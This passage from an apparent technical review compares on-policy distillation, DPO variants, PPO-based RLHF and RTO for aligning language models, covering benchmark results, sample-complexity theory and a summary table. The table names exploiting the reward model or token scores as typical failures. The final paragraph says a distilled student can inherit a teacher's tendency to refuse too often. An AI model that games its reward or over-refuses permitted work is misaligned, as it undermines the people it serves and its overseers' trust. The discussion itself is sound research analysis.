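The rows come from different papers with different data, so they can't be used to rank the methods. TDPO's results come from papers that used it as a baseline, and its authors might have tuned it better. The 2D-DPO gains on Arena-Hard are smaller than the benchmark's margin of error, which is about two points either way. A version of 2D-DPO that used only the helpfulness ratings came within half a point of the full method on both benchmarks, so the other four ratings added little.

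RTO has the largest gains, but it also differs the most from DPO. The DPO variants train on a fixed set of responses, while RTO's student generates new ones throughout training. Part of RTO's lead over DPO comes from this difference, since PPO without token scores beat DPO by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.8 on Arena-Hard in the same experiment.

### Do token rewards need less data in theory?

Zhong and colleagues argue that token rewards can exponentially reduce the number of samples a learner needs. Suppose a strong model's probabilities define the reward, and the learner must find the response that this model considers most likely. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a learner that sees only the total reward for each response may have to try all Aᴴ responses.

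A learner with token rewards can identify where a response goes wrong and rule out every response that begins the same way. If the best response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ), where A is the vocabulary size, Zhong and colleagues calculate that the learner needs at most A^(ξ+1) samples. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, responses of length 20 and a best response with a probability of 1%, that is 1,000 samples instead of 10²⁰. The bound seems to omit a factor of up to H, the response length, because the learner can go wrong at every position. Including that factor raises the number to at most 20,000, which is still far below 10²⁰.

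Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study learning from a fixed dataset and prove that rewards for whole responses are statistically about as good as rewards for each step. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then trains on those step rewards as if someone had measured them. The error in a policy's estimated reward is at most proportional to

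H^(3/2) √(C log(N/δ) / n)

where n is the number of responses, N the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some step and how often the data contains it.

Jia and colleagues show that when a model is fitted to totals, errors in scoring individual steps can cancel only to a limited extent if many routes lead into and out of the same state. If the first half of one route were scored too high, the second half of every route that continues from that state would have to be scored too low to compensate, and the mismatch would show up in the totals.

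Both results can be true because they assume different things about the data. Zhong and colleagues' learner starts with no data and has to search for good responses. If it gathered responses at random, it would find the best one with probability A^(−H), so C would be as large as Aᴴ and the second bound would be exponential too. If the starting model already writes the best response 1% of the time, C is at most 100 for a policy that always writes it. Response-level rewards can then be enough, if the learning algorithm avoids responses that the data covers poorly.

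Good coverage is hard to achieve for text. Each prefix contains its whole history, so different token sequences never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure then becomes a ratio of probabilities for entire responses. If a policy doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token response, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Their strongest improvements over earlier theory apply to problems such as robotics, where different sequences of actions can lead to the same state.

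Zhong and colleagues' exponential saving also assumes exact token rewards from a strong model, as in distillation, whereas RTO has to infer its token rewards from comparisons of whole responses. Their separate theorem for that case assumes that rewards are linear in known features. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, if the data covers the best policy. The exponential result therefore supports having a good teacher more than it supports RTO.

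*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), studies learners that explore. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from final outcomes when a single distribution of data could cover all the policies under consideration. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward features when learning from outcomes, but only quadratically when learning from step rewards. Exploration can therefore require finer feedback even in a very short task.

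Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy works as a step reward, whereas Q-values can lead to a worse policy. Advantages measure only the change in the prospect of success at each step, so summing them doesn't count the same prospect repeatedly, as summing Q-values does. DPO's token scores behave like advantages, at least in the ideal case.

### Training on the same data both ways

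Distillation and direct optimisation can start from the same model and use the same data. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, collect a fixed batch of responses and label each one right or wrong. In one version of their method, a copy of the model trains on DPO's implicit reward, but each response has its own label and needs no partner for comparison. After many updates on the same batch, this copy becomes the teacher. The original model then trains by a PPO-style update in which each token's advantage is

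log [teacher(yₜ | sₜ) / original(yₜ | sₜ)]

after rescaling. This has the form of DPO's token score.

The first-stage experiments used two reasoning models of 3 and 4 billion parameters and 1,000 mathematics prompts. The models kept learning from the batch for dozens of updates, compared with the usual four or so. But long training also made the model drift from the original, and a stricter KL limit only lowered its best performance. The distilled student matched or outperformed the teacher while staying much closer to the original model. Much of the teacher's change was therefore unnecessary for its improvement.

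The student can outperform its teacher because the denominator stays fixed, which keeps the signal from fading as the two models converge. This is useful evidence on whether distillation adds anything when the teacher has no extra information. The labels marked mathematics answers as right or wrong, so the result doesn't show how the two approaches compare on human preferences.

In *CTPD*, Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in a single loss. They use a stronger teacher as the reference model in DPO, with token weights based on TIS-DPO. To handle different tokenizers, they compare the models over spans of text whose boundaries both tokenizers share. The optimal policy under this loss is the teacher's distribution adjusted by the preferences, rather than a copy of the teacher. They report better results than existing distillation methods.

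Qwen's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning doesn't settle this question either, because the reinforcement learning wasn't based on preferences. The MiMo student's decline in creative writing suggests that distillation may do less well where quality is a matter of taste.

### What each approach needs and where it stops

| | On-policy distillation | DPO | RLHF with PPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
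| Data | Prompts | Compared responses | Compared responses and prompts | Compared responses and prompts |
| Signal | Every token | One comparison per pair | One score per response, plus a KL penalty | Every token, plus one score per response |
| Writing during training | Student | None | Student | Student |
| Other models | Teacher | Reference | Reference, reward and value models | The same three and a DPO model |
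| Source of guidance | An expert that can continue the student's text | A judge of finished responses | A judge of finished responses | A judge of finished responses |
| Target | The teacher | The reference, adjusted by preferences | The reference, adjusted by rewards | The reference, adjusted by both |
| Typical failure | Bad advice on unfamiliar prefixes | Outdated responses and blame on harmless tokens | Exploiting the reward model | Exploiting the token scores |

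Distillation needs the least new data, because the teacher model can score any response to any prompt. But preference comparisons can come from people when no teacher model exists, and developers can reuse them to train later models.

DPO takes the least compute, since the student doesn't generate text during training. Among its variants, TGDPO also needs a complete DPO run beforehand, TIS-DPO needs two extra models, and 2D-DPO needs five sets of ratings for every sentence. Zhong and colleagues estimate that RTO takes about as much compute as ordinary RLHF, because its smaller reward and value models offset the additional DPO model. Distillation replaces the reward and value models with one teacher, which may be much larger than the student.

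Token-level guidance from a teacher requires one that is good at the task and still gives sensible probabilities after the student makes a mistake, while preference-based training only requires a judge who can recognise the better of two responses. Many people can tell which of two summaries is clearer without being able to write either. When the available teacher is weak or reasons too differently from the student, preferences may be the only workable source of guidance.

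Ordinary distillation trains a student to imitate its teacher, including behaviour that people dislike. Suppose readers prefer answers that admit uncertainty, but every available model does so in only 5% of its answers. A student that copies one of these models perfectly will also admit uncertainty 5% of the time. If the student trains on preference comparisons instead, with a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.25, the odds of admitting uncertainty rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This raises the share from 5% to 74%, well above that of any model it could have copied.

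Preference training is also limited by the reference model. The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward, so a response that the reference would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is very large. If no such response appears in the comparisons, the judge cannot prefer it. A teacher that already has the missing skill can help the student learn it, particularly with forward KL. Distillation is limited by the teacher in turn, though extrapolating past the teacher can raise that limit somewhat.

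In the original form of RLHF, the preferences reflect the judgement of labellers and of the people who write their instructions. In much recent preference research, a model does the judging instead. Zhu and colleagues had each student model write five answers per prompt, and a reward model chose the best and the worst for training. Language models also judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, so the gains in this section measure agreement with automatic judges.

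Distillation passes on human preferences only as far as the teacher has learned them. If people trained the teacher to be brief, the student will probably become brief too, but it will also inherit any tendency to refuse too often. People don't judge the student's responses during distillation, so a new fault that the teacher doesn't penalize can go unnoticed. Developers who train specialists on preferences and then distil them into one model can keep both kinds of guidance, but they still need people to compare the final model's responses.
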